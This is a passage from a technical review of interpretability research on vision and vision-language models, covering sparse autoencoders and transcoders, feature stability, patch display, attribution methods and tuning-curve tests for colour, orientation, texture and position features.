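Damianos and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every decoder layer of Gemma 3, with the same dictionary size and sparsity, and with the MLP's output as the target for both. The average FVUs were almost the same, at 0.048 for the SAEs and 0.049 for the transcoders.

The researchers then used each dictionary to score how much every image patch contributed to a caption word, usually a noun or adjective. They removed the highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability. In the examples they present, the transcoders' patches matched the word better, and removing them lowered its probability more. When the question was arithmetic and the picture irrelevant, removing the patches had almost no effect.

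This says little about individual visual features. The score multiplies each feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with a gradient g, which measures how the word's score responds to the MLP's output. Added up over all the features in a layer, the result is

(ŷ − b_dec) · g

The total depends on the dictionary's whole prediction, not on how the dictionary divides it into features. Two dictionaries that reproduce the MLP well should produce nearly the same map, so any difference comes from their reconstruction errors or offsets. The comparison also does not report colour words separately.

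### The choice of training images

Yang and colleagues trained on 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens each, 144,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Images appear in 60% of these examples, but each image provides only 256 tokens. The training data therefore contains about 55 million image tokens and 295 million text tokens, not counting the text that accompanies the images. If every token counts equally, less than a sixth of the training concerns images.

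Training on images as well as text lowered the FVU at every layer compared with text alone, most in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain. But they measured each transcoder's FVU on the kind of data it was trained on, so the image tokens may simply have been easier to predict.

Damianos and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens of text, then on 300 million tokens from a mixture that included CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes that show the same simple shapes in different colours and materials. CLEVR separates colour from object better than photographs do, so it might help a transcoder learn cleaner colour features, but Damianos and colleagues did not test this.

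### Whether another training run finds the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may be an accident of training.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports more of this instability in a vision model than in a language model. TopK SAEs scored 0.433 on DINOv2 and 0.200 on Pythia-160M (lower is more stable). Archetypal SAEs, which restrict the decoder vectors to mixtures of real activations to improve stability, scored 0.243 on DINOv2, but ordinary SAEs that all started from the same cluster centres scored 0.068. Runs with the same starting point are likely to end up close together, so a low score from such runs does not show that the features are right.

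Agreement between independent runs is better evidence. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90). As the number of true features grew from about 3,000 to about 12,000, the average similarity between a TopK SAE's features and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.18. The paper's remedy is to drop the encoder and optimise the activations separately for each input. This does not carry over directly to transcoders, because it fits the activations to the vector being reconstructed, whereas a transcoder must compute them from the MLP's input.

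The closest evidence on transcoders comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who studied the same Gemma model as Yang and colleagues, but on text. At layer 22, about 9,800 features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a strong match in a second run, compared with about 22,000 in a dictionary of a million. A dictionary roughly 30 times larger therefore gave little more than twice as many reproducible features, which weakens the case that a much larger dictionary would separate the low-level properties.

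Many of the reproducible features matched single MLP neurons, and such features were rare in early layers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that SAE features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally become more stable with depth. If the same is true for image tokens, features may be least reproducible in the layers where researchers expect colour and texture.

Allowing more features to fire can also reduce stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of SAE features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. This is a reason to check the stability of transcoders with 1,024 active features, although the number at which stability is lost may differ between models. The paper also predicts stability from six statistics of a single run, so researchers can screen features without a second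 run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

### Random baselines

High interpretability scores are weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues trained language-model SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder vectors kept close to their random starting directions. These baselines scored up to 0.87 for automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of whether individual features match known concepts, the baselines scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

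Feature stability distinguishes trained models from random ones more clearly than automatic explanations do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared SAEs on a trained GPT-2 with SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features was much lower in the random model, even though automatic explanations can look plausible there too.

None of these studies tested transcoders on image tokens. A random-weight control would be especially useful for colour, because colour is already present in the pixels. An untrained vision model could still pass it on, so a transcoder might find a stable colour feature that isn't evidence of anything the model learned in training.

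### Telling a poor dictionary from a poor display

Linear probes can help locate the fault. A researcher can train probes to read the colour of an image region from the MLP's input, from its output and from the transcoder's prediction of that output, then check whether any single feature's activation varies with the colour.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The input contains the colour, but the output does not | The MLP does not write colour at this layer, so an SAE on the residual stream is a better choice |
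| The output contains the colour, but the transcoder's prediction does not | The dictionary has lost it |
| The prediction contains the colour, but no single feature follows it | The dictionary spreads it over several features |
| One feature follows the colour in separate training runs, but its top images look unrelated | The display is at fault |

Circuit traces can also reveal missing features. Yang and colleagues keep the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction as a separate error term. If a change of colour affects the model's answer mainly through the error terms, the dictionary is missing something the model uses. If showing the active patches makes the same features clear without retraining, the problem was how the features were displayed, as it was for many SAE features in early encoder layers.

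The dead and near-duplicate features in Yang and colleagues' transcoders suggest that the dictionary is at fault. But the paper reports neither the FVU for image tokens alone nor the agreement between training runs, so a poor display of the features could still account for much of the researchers' difficulty.

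## Looking at patches and tracing what made them fire

If the problem lies in how a feature is displayed, the simplest remedy is to show the patch on which it fired beside the full image. Sometimes the patch doesn't explain the activation either, because the feature responded to something elsewhere in the image. One then has to trace which parts of the image caused the feature to fire. Most of the evidence for both methods comes from SAEs on vision encoders, so applying the methods to transcoders, especially in a language decoder, involves some extrapolation.

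### How to display a patch

Researchers who study language models usually highlight the token on which a feature fired, so that nobody has to search a whole document for it. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to transformers that generate images, does much the same with pictures:

1. For each image, compute the feature's activation on every token and find the largest.
2. If the largest activation is positive, cut out a square centred on that token's place in the image.
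3. Keep the square and its activation as evidence for the feature.

Each image supplies at most one square, so one photograph of a clear sky can't fill the display. Taking the maximum over tokens also avoids diluting the activations of features that fire on small regions, as averaging does.

Lim and colleagues developed an earlier patch-level method, PatchSAE. They multiplied each patch by the feature's activation there, which leaves the active region visible and darkens the rest. In two pictures of hens, they found a hen feature that was active in both, and features for "yellow" and "net" that were each active in only one. But they chose each feature's reference images by mean activation, so the best examples of a small pattern may be left out, and masking can't fix that. They also concentrated on a late layer of CLIP, where low-level features are probably less common.

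One of their statistics could help narrow the search for low-level features. For each feature, they added up the activations of the reference images in each object class c and divided by the total to get a share p_c. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero if every reference image belongs to the same class. Ten equally strong images from ten different classes give an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. A feature for yellow should fire on lemons, taxis and canaries, so its entropy should be high. Lim and colleagues found that when a feature fired often and strongly, high entropy could indicate that its reference images shared a visual style. But many high-entropy features that fired rarely and weakly were uninterpretable, so entropy is better for shortlisting features than for naming them.

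### A study of 6,600 features

The largest body of evidence for patch display comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP, DINOv2 and an image classifier, using all the tokens from ImageNet photographs. For each layer, they chose an SAE with an FVU below 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed more features, or more of them active, to reach that level, so the early layers were among the easiest to reproduce.

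The display for each feature showed the patches that activated it most, along with the full images and their class labels. It also showed an estimate of which classes the feature would favour if it were passed directly to the model's final layer. The labels and the estimate helped mainly in late layers.

To test whether people could interpret the features, the researchers drew 640 displays per layer at random from a mixture of SAE features and raw neurons. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no background in the field, who each spent about two hours on the task. Without knowing which type they were seeing, raters answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether each display was interpretable. Both groups found the SAE features significantly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers because of features for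 things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

The annotation was a separate exercise. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer, and the total of 6,600 works out at 11 layers in each of the three models. They cross-checked each other's labels and sorted the features into categories. These are the definitions of the four low-level ones:

| Category | What the annotators had to see |
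|---|---|
| Colour | Consistent colouring, an abrupt change of colour, or something else related to colour |
| Texture | A recurring texture or a repetitive pattern |
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle or a rectangle, within a patch |

The other categories covered objects, broader meanings, backgrounds, fixed positions in the image, miscellaneous patterns, features with several unrelated meanings and features that nobody could interpret.

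The definitions overlap. The border between a red area and a green one is an abrupt change of colour, but it is also a line. The researchers count the sky as an object, so a feature that fires on plain blue patches might go under either "colour" or "object". The number of features in each category is therefore only approximate, but all three models showed a similar overall trend, with low-level features in the early layers and objects in the later ones.

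The researchers labelled early features that whole images had left unclear, and also estimated which features contributed to particular classifications. Low-level features appear throughout these traces. When the classifier recognised a Granny Smith apple, the main features in layers 0 to 5 were for green, and features for round shapes appeared at layer 6. Fur texture contributed to "tabby" in layers 1 and 2. For the lettering on a street sign, the traced features were first for stripes, then for diagonal lines and then for curves. In CLIP, a layer 3 feature for uniform blue helped the model recognise a mobile phone. If these labels are right, the display recovered colours and textures that the models use, which Yang and colleagues could not do reliably in Gemma 3.

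### Why a corner can disappear

The study's L-shaped corner feature fires only when the corner is aligned with the patch grid, so the boundaries of a patch matter as well as its contents.

The classifier computes each token from a separate 16 × 16 pixel patch, so a corner inside one patch produces a single token vector. If the image shifts by half a patch, the corner's horizontal arm may fall in one patch and its vertical arm in another. Each patch then contains only a line, and neither token resembles the original. Attention could combine the two lines, but the feature comes from the first layer and evidently doesn't benefit from that.

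Convolutional networks handle this better because they apply the same small filter at closely spaced positions, so moving a corner mostly changes where the detector fires. In the vision transformers, the researchers found that early representations were tied more closely to individual patches.

A feature that fires only when a corner lies entirely inside one patch can seem mislabelled. A corner 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high fits inside a 16-pixel patch at 9 of the 16 possible horizontal offsets and 9 of the 16 vertical ones, or about 32% of all positions. Someone who labelled the feature "corner" and tested it on random pictures of corners might find that it usually didn't fire, and mistakenly conclude that the label was wrong. Drawing the patch grid on the display would reveal the condition, as would shifting the image a few pixels at a time and recording the activation.

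### Whether coherent patches prove a label

The study's annotators wrote the labels while looking at each feature's strongest patches, and the raters judged interpretability from the same kind of display. Nobody had to predict how a feature would respond to patches they hadn't seen. A high rating therefore means only that the top patches seemed to have something in common, and cross-checking the labels against the same patches doesn't add independent evidence.

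The objection is especially strong in early layers. A token there is still close to a linear function of its patch's pixels, so the patches furthest along almost any direction are likely to look alike. Small crops also have less room for visible differences. Some of the coherence in early layers may therefore come from the architecture and the crop size rather than from what the SAE has learned.

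The comparison with neurons partly addresses the concern that this format makes every direction in activation space look meaningful. Each neuron also corresponds to a direction, and the raters saw its strongest patches in the same format, but neurons scored lower than SAE features at every layer. The study did not include random directions, which would have been a stricter control, and it did not measure how much the ratings fall when the patches are missing.

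The researchers also checked a few labels in other ways. They compared some line and position features with controlled or measured properties of the input, and they tested several object-like features by removing them. For example, ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and a graffiti feature was among those that contributed to the classification "freight car". The researchers removed this feature and a similar one for each of six other classes, then tested how well the model could distinguish images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy barely changed (from 0.849 to 0.848).

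Removing the feature labelled "graffiti" made the model less dependent on graffiti, which probably would not have happened if the label were wrong, so the result supports the labels. However, all seven features tested came from layer 9 and stood for things like bird feeders and water jets. The colour and texture labels in the early layers have not been tested in a comparable way, so they remain plausible hypotheses that still need checking on new images.

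### Tracing an activation back to the image

Showing a patch is only useful if its content made the feature fire. Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation to check this. For a single activation, they scored how much each input patch contributed. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. Their encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, and they trained the SAEs on 500 million image patches.

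A feature named "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of background floor. The attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another feature, for a roaring face, fired only when eyes and a nose were present as well as an open mouth. The strongest patches alone would have suggested a floor in the first case and probably a mouth in the second.

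Their preferred way of computing the scores is AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. It starts with the feature's activation and passes that amount backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each step. The basic rule for a linear step is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_m x_m w_mj) R_j

Here x_i is an input to the step, w_ij is its weight towards output j, and R_j is the amount assigned to that output. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an activation of 4, they receive 3 and 1. An input that lowers the activation receives a negative amount.

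Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and *HiLRP* (2026) summarises how AttnLRP treats them. AttnLRP uses a Taylor approximation for the softmax, which turns similarities between tokens into attention weights. Where the model multiplies attention weights by value vectors, AttnLRP divides the amount equally between the two. It passes the amount through normalisation layers unchanged. These rules are meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer, so that one can read a patch's final score as its share of the activation.

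Han and colleagues compared AttnLRP with three alternatives. A plain gradient measures how the activation responds to a tiny change in each pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributes. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the actual image. KernelSHAP hides many different sets of patches and uses the results to fit a score for each patch.

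### The insertion test

The comparison used an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds patches from the original in the method's ranked order, highest first. The researcher records the feature's activation after each addition. A good ranking restores the activation after a few patches, which gives a large area under the curve of activation against patches added.

The baseline ranked patches by how strongly the feature fired on them. Throughout the network, the attribution rankings restored the activation much faster than this baseline, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. Attribution gave a modest gain even for features that fire in the right place, so the patch where a feature fires most strongly is sometimes only part of the cause.

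This is better evidence than a sensible-looking heatmap, because it measures how the feature responds when the image changes. But after the first patch the baseline is a weak comparison, because it adds other patches where the feature fires, and these may have nothing to do with the activation under study. For instance, a brick-texture feature may fire independently on fifty patches of a brick wall, in which case the second patch contributes little to the activation on the first.

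The blank background is a bigger problem for low-level features. Placing a patch on an empty canvas creates sharp edges and colour contrast around it. This may be harmless for a dog feature, but a feature for edges or colour contrast could respond to the border itself. A grey or black canvas is also a large area of uniform colour. Repeating the test against several background colours, or against a blurred copy of the image, would show how much this matters. Han and colleagues don't report separate results for colours, textures or lines.

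An attribution method that works on CLIP may not work on another model. *HiLRP* compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. According to that comparison, AttnLRP keeps total relevance constant only in transformers such as CLIP, where every token can attend to every other at a single resolution. Gemma 3's decoder also handles text tokens and restricts attention in some layers, so anyone applying AttnLRP there should repeat the insertion test first.

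### Where features fire in the wrong place

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted the displaced ones, which fire in a different place from their cause. Displaced features were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. Many of the late cases were abstract, such as "three", or combined several things, such as "knight in armour".

These percentages are imprecise. With a count of 14 in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and a count of zero is compatible with a share of 3%. The first 100 features may also be atypical. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which train the earliest features to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones, so the earliest features tend to be more general. The rise between early and late layers is large enough to hold despite both problems, but 14% is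 not a reliable estimate for vision models in general.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) provides independent support from a different encoder, DINO. It describes features that fire widely across an image but not on the main object, and calls them "Elsewhere" concepts. Removing the object makes them disappear, even though they look like background detectors. RISE, an attribution method that covers random parts of the image and measures the effect, identified the object as the most important cause.

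Features like these could easily be mistaken for texture features. Suppose a feature fires on the background whenever a dog is present, and most of the dogs in the collection are standing on grass. Its strongest patches would all be grass, and an annotator might confidently call it a grass-texture feature, even though it would not fire on an empty lawn. Because the patches would look coherent, viewing them would not reveal the mistake. Tracing what made the feature fire would reveal it, as would testing the feature on a few photographs of grass without a dog.

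This evidence suggests that showing patches should usually be enough for early encoder layers. Few features there are displaced, and the ones Han and colleagues found were on the class token, which is easy to exclude. In later layers, researchers should compute an attribution map before accepting a label, particularly one that names a background texture.

### What changes in a language decoder

Gemma 3's decoder is a harder case, because its image tokens have already passed through all of the encoder's attention layers, and each is an average over a 4 × 4 block of encoder tokens. If only one of those 16 tokens carries information about a thin line, averaging reduces that information to one sixteenth of its original strength.

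This suggests that patch display will be less reliable in the decoder, even in its first layer, than in early encoder layers. That inference comes from SAEs on other models and may be too pessimistic. At layer 22 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L/14, about 86% of the sampled features still fired in the right place. If Gemma's encoder behaves similarly, most decoder tokens may still represent their own part of the image, and displaying the corresponding 56 × 56-pixel squares could work for many features.

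Existing work on transcoders doesn't settle whether looking at patches makes features clearer. Ding and colleagues found that perceptual features such as colours and simple shapes were prominent in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2. However, they averaged each feature's activation over the patches and labelled features using annotations of whole icons, so they didn't test this.

Chatzoudis and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to measure how much each layer's features contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of later layers. For patch tokens, most of the output at a given layer came from features at that same layer. The first layer still contributed noticeably at every depth, and the researchers suggest that edges and textures may persist through the network. Their scores show how much each layer contributes, but not which parts of the image the contributions depend on. A feature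 in the same layer as the output can still depend on a distant patch, because attention has already brought that patch's information into the token. The researchers leave finding visual primitives in early layers to future work.

Their results also suggest starting with an encoder that uses small patches. The transcoders reproduced a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches better than one with 32-pixel patches on all three datasets. With TopK on ImageNet-100, for example, the average R² was 0.945 for the smaller patches and 0.900 for the larger ones. Chatzoudis and colleagues think this is because a smaller patch gives each token simpler content. If so, the crops should also be easier to name, since each has less in it.

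Damianos and colleagues came closest to a test in Gemma 3's decoder by removing the ten patches that their transcoders ranked as most important for a caption word. To draw the patches on the image, they matched each decoder token to its own position in the grid. This assumes that a token's information comes from the pixels at that position, which still needs checking. Because their scores combine all the features, the scores can be used to identify which region supports the word "red", but not which feature responds to red.

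### How attribution differs from the attention maps used for Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues tried to show which part of an image contributed to each token, using attention rollout. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) notes that rollout assumes attention weights combine linearly along the paths between tokens. A weight determines how much of another token's value vector the model copies, but it doesn't show what that vector contains. The model might attend strongly to a patch of sky and copy information about brightness, which would be relevant to a brightness feature but not to a stripe feature.

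AttnLRP starts from the encoder vector of one feature, so the brightness feature and the stripe feature can have different maps even when they fire on the same token. It also follows content through the value vectors and the MLPs, and it can show that a patch reduced the activation. Rollout uses only the attention weights, which are never negative. Yang and colleagues applied it only to the last few encoder layers, which assumes that each token entering those layers still describes its own patch.

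| Work | What it shows | Separate result for each feature | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Where the feature fires | Yes | SAE on a late CLIP layer |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | The patches where it fires most strongly | Yes | SAEs on three encoders |
| Han and colleagues | Which patches caused it to fire | Yes | SAEs on every layer of CLIP |
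| Yang and colleagues | Which regions an image token drew on | No, one map per token | Transcoders in Gemma 3's decoder |
| Damianos and colleagues | Which patches support an output word | No, all features added together | SAEs and transcoders in Gemma 3's decoder |

The attention maps take much less computation, since one set of maps serves every feature. Yang and colleagues prepared them for all 28,000 images in about two hours on a single GPU. Attribution requires a forward and a backward pass for each activation, which Han and colleagues list as a limitation. It is still manageable for a selected group of features. Explaining ten examples for each of 1,000 features would take 10,000 such pairs of passes. By comparison, Yang and colleagues ran 28,000 images through the model just to collect examples.

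### Testing patch display on transcoders

Han and colleagues' method would need little change to work on a transcoder, because a transcoder's encoder has the same form as an SAE's. The calculation would start from the feature's activation, before TopK, at the token where the feature fires. In Gemma 3, it would then go back through the earlier decoder layers, the projection, the averaging step and the vision encoder to the 4,096 original patches.

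It would be useful to measure the share of the activation that comes from the 16 patches directly beneath the token. If the share were near 100%, a researcher could show just the 56-pixel square. If it were small, the square would be misleading, and the display should show the patches with the highest scores instead.

A rougher check, without attribution, would be to keep the pixels beneath the active token, replace the rest of the image with a plain colour, and measure how much of the activation remains. The check would need several replacement colours, for the same reason as in the insertion test. If a feature for orange keeps most of its activation with every replacement colour, its cause is local.

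The value of displaying the patches would be easier to measure in an encoder. With the CLIP transcoders that Joseph and colleagues released, researchers could take a random sample of early features and show one group of raters whole images and another group the same images with the active patches beside them. Each group would then predict which of several new patches activate the feature. Including random directions in the sample would show how much of any improvement comes just from looking at small, similar patches.

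## Measuring a feature's response to controlled images

Suppose a feature's strongest patches all show grass, and attribution confirms that those patches made it fire. The feature could still be responding to green, to thin upright lines or to grass itself, because photographs seldom show one without the others. To find out which, a researcher can make images in which only one property changes and record the feature's activation on each. A plot of activation against that property is called a tuning curve, which neuroscientists have long used to describe cells in the visual cortex.

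Researchers have measured tuning curves for SAE features that respond to curves and stripes. Most tests of colour and texture cover only single neurons or whole layers, and none of the studies discussed here ran such a test on a transcoder.

### How to run the test

1. Choose one property and sample its whole range densely. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used striped patterns called gratings at 36 orientations, 5° apart. A colour test could use 36 hues, 10° apart.
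2. Fit the pattern to the patch grid. A line or corner should lie inside one patch, and a plain colour should fill at least one. In Gemma 3's decoder, a colour needs to fill a block of 56 × 56 pixels, the area that each image token covers.
3. Keep brightness and contrast constant. Changing only the hue setting in an image editor doesn't do this. On a standard screen, pure yellow has about 13 times the luminance of pure blue, so a brightness feature could look like a yellow feature. Colours of equal luminance avoid the problem.
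4. Repeat the test at several positions. For gratings, also shift the stripes sideways. The maximum over patches suits small patterns, while the mean is adequate for patterns that fill the image.
5. Record the activation before and after TopK. A zero after TopK may only mean that other features responded more strongly.
6. Plot the results next to the feature's activations on photographs, so that a weak response doesn't look like a strong one.

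Contrast can be tested separately. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which studies models of the mouse visual cortex, measures how each unit's response changes with contrast, using the orientation and stripe width that activate the unit most. The same approach would show whether a transcoder feature that seems inactive responds only at higher contrast.

The background matters too. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, made 440,000 images of a plain shape on a plain background and had a version of CLIP match each one to a colour name. When a coloured shape was on a black, white or grey background, CLIP chose the shape's colour in 91% of cases. When the background was also coloured, it chose the background's colour in 79%. These results describe the model's final answers rather than its feature activations, but they suggest using a neutral background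 for a hue test.

The test takes little compute because the same set of images can be used for every feature in every layer. Mohan and colleagues use 720 images, which combine 36 orientations, four sideways shifts and five stripe widths. Yang and colleagues used far more images to collect their examples.

### Turning a tuning curve into a number

With thousands of features, nobody can inspect every curve, so researchers summarise each one with a selectivity score. For hue, one can treat each activation r as an arrow of length r that points in the direction of its hue θ. The score is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths:

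S = |Σ r e^(iθ)| / Σ r

Suppose a feature's activations are 6, 2, 0 and 2 at hues of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The arrows at 90° and 270° cancel, which leaves an arrow of length 6 pointing to 0°, or red. The activations add up to 10, so the selectivity is 6/10, or 0.6.

A feature that responds equally to every hue scores 0, and one that responds to a single hue scores 1. A feature whose response follows 1 + cos θ, where θ is the hue angle, scores 0.5. Mohan and colleagues use the same formula for orientation but double the angles, because a stripe looks the same when rotated by 180°.

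The selectivity score can be zero for a feature that clearly distinguishes colours, such as one with activations of 5, 0, 5 and 0. It can be high for a feature that barely distinguishes them if researchers first subtract the lowest activation from the whole curve. Activations of 106, 102, 100 and 102 also score 0.6 with the subtraction, compared with about 0.015 without it. Mohan and colleagues subtract because some of their units can have negative values. Transcoder features with a ReLU are never negative, so they don't need this step.

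To check whether a score could have arisen by chance, Mohan and colleagues shuffle the orientation labels many times and recalculate the score each time. They score each unit at its best of five stripe widths, so they do the same for every shuffle. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of shuffles score at least as high.

The hue example would fail this check because a third of all orderings of 6, 2, 0 and 2 match its selectivity of 0.6, though none exceeds it. No set of four activations could pass, which is one reason to sample hue densely. Even with dense sampling, a 5% threshold would let through about 2,000 of the 40,960 features in one of Damianos and colleagues' transcoders if none had a real preference. A smooth but tiny variation would also pass, so researchers still need to check the size of the response.

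### Tests with curves and stripes

Gorton tested SAE features in InceptionV1's fifth layer with synthetic curves that varied in orientation and radius, as an earlier study had done with the network's neurons. The resulting tuning curves revealed the features that fill the gaps between the known curve-detecting neurons. Gorton reported activations in standard deviations, which shows how unusual each response was. The synthetic curves showed which orientations each feature covers more precisely than top-activating photographs would have, though the photographs could have suggested that these features detect curves.

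This SAE was trained only on the neurons in one branch of the layer, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. Gorton later trained SAEs on all the branches together and found that many features were spread across them. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the original branch, so the main result probably holds, but the SAE may have missed other features.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a similar test on a vision transformer. The researchers drew a curve in every patch, varying its angle and curvature. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each image, then the highest among all the images with the same angle. Each curve feature in the second layer fired at a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle. This result supports the curve labels more strongly than the annotators' inspection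 of top patches does.

Drawing one curve per patch avoids splitting a curve across the grid, but neighbouring curves might contribute to the response. Testing an image with only one curve could show whether they do. Taking the maximum also hides the effect of curvature, because a feature that responds only to tight curves and one that responds to curves of any tightness could produce the same plot.

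Mohan and colleagues ran the broadest test, on SAE features at nine depths of several vision transformers. Early layers generally had more orientation-selective features than later ones. The features' tuning widths were mostly within the range found in the visual cortex. How deep into the model orientation tuning persisted depended on how the model was trained. It disappeared earliest in AIMv2, which was trained to predict images piece by piece, and persisted deepest in MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches.

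A linear model that read the whole layer explained more than 95% of the variation in orientation in every layer tested, even where orientation had little influence on the overall arrangement of the activations. A layer can therefore retain a low-level property even if few of its features represent it. This may be relevant to Gemma 3's decoder, since the study included SigLIP 2, a relative of Gemma 3's encoder.

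The researchers trained each dictionary of only 2,048 features on just 256 photographs. They rotated the photographs at random so that the usual excess of horizontal and vertical lines would not bias the features. Even the finest grating had only about five cycles across a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches, so each cycle spanned roughly three patches. The test could therefore miss a feature that responds to fine stripes within a single patch.

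### Features that respond to position

Position needs no synthetic images, because every photograph already contains every position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature fires there. This quantity is the mutual information:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

Here T is the number of patches in an image, f_p is how often the feature fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. If position makes no difference, every f_p equals f and the result is zero. The researchers classed a feature as a position detector if the result was above 0.05, and report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. These features fired on particular rows, columns or patches in early layers, and over more diffuse areas in later layers.

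The threshold can exclude very precise features. On a 14 × 14 grid, a feature that always fires on one row and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms, but one that always fires on exactly one patch scores only 0.03, which is below the threshold.

The position test also helps check colour labels. Skies are usually at the top of a photograph, so a feature that responds to the upper rows could have mostly blue patches among its top examples.

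### One property spread over several features

A dictionary may not have a single feature for a continuous property such as hue or orientation. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) repeated the curve test on InceptionV1 with a dictionary whose units are blocks of 16 directions instead of single directions. One block responded to curves at every orientation, and the pattern of activity inside it changed with the angle. Fel and colleagues argue that individual neurons and SAE features each show a slice of this structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same effect for years and days of the week, where each SAE feature responds to a limited range and the ranges overlap.

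If hue works this way, researchers should expect a group of features with overlapping tuning curves. One member of the group might fire only for yellowish greens and be mistaken for a failed green feature.

The curves may also differ in width. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) learned a sparse code from colours, not from a network's activations. When each unit computed a linear projection, all the tuning curves had the same shape. When the units interacted to represent each colour, the red and blue curves became broader than the green and yellow ones. TopK also makes features affect each other, since only a limited number can stay active, so it could distort a transcoder's hue curves. Comparing activations before and after TopK would reveal any distortion.

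### Tests with colour, lighting and texture

*LOCUS* (2026) comes closest to a colour test on dictionary features. It trained an SAE on image tokens inside an image generator, using images in ten colours. The paper describes 148 of the 256 features as monosemantic, and together these cover all ten colours. A linear probe identified the colour in 66.3% of cases from the SAE's activations and in 67.1% from the original vectors, so the SAE preserved nearly all the colour information the probe could use. This result may not apply to vision encoders, which can discard colour information that a generator needs for drawing. Ten colour categories are also too few for a detailed tuning curve.

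*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) varied the hue of images in small steps and found that the effect on several vision models' activations had a simple structure shared across objects. This is promising for a dictionary, because a colour feature is most useful if it responds to the same colour on a car and on a leaf. But the paper measured whole layers, so it does not show that any single feature varies with hue.

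Arias and colleagues studied individual neurons in a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The distribution of hues that the colour-selective neurons preferred had a correlation of 0.965 with the distribution of hues in ImageNet. If dictionaries follow the same pattern, they will have few features for colours that are rare in photographs, and a hue test may show gaps.

To study lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun around them. In a dictionary for DINOv3's final layer, they looked for blocks that varied with the lighting on every object. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object, and another tracked the size of its shadow. The renderer supplied the true luminance, and the first block's activation matched it at every height of the sun. These units are also blocks rather than single features, so an ordinary SAE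 or transcoder might divide lighting among many features.

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, provide a useful set of texture stimuli. They made three synthetic versions of 5,640 texture photographs:

- a black-and-white pattern based only on correlations within blocks of 2 × 2 pixels
- a greyscale pattern that matches the photograph's statistics at several scales
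- a colour pattern that matches correlations inside a convolutional network and keeps much of the recognisable content

They compared whole layers of CLIP, DINOv2, the image-generating transformer iGPT and the convolutional network VGG-19. The three transformers, but not VGG-19, represented the synthetic textures in similar ways. The transformers' representations also predicted the judgements of 51 people better than VGG-19's did.

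The same images could show what a texture feature depends on. If a "woven" feature fires on the greyscale version but not on the black-and-white one, it depends on structure larger than a few pixels and not on colour.

| Work | Property varied | What the researchers measured | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | Orientation and radius of curves | SAE features | InceptionV1 |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Angle of curves | SAE features | Vision transformer |
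| Mohan and colleagues | Orientation of stripes | SAE features, neurons and whole layers | Several vision transformers |
| Fel and colleagues | Orientation of curves, lighting | Blocks of directions | InceptionV1, DINOv3 |
| *LOCUS* | Ten colours | SAE features | Image generator |
| *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* | Hue | Whole layers | Several vision models |
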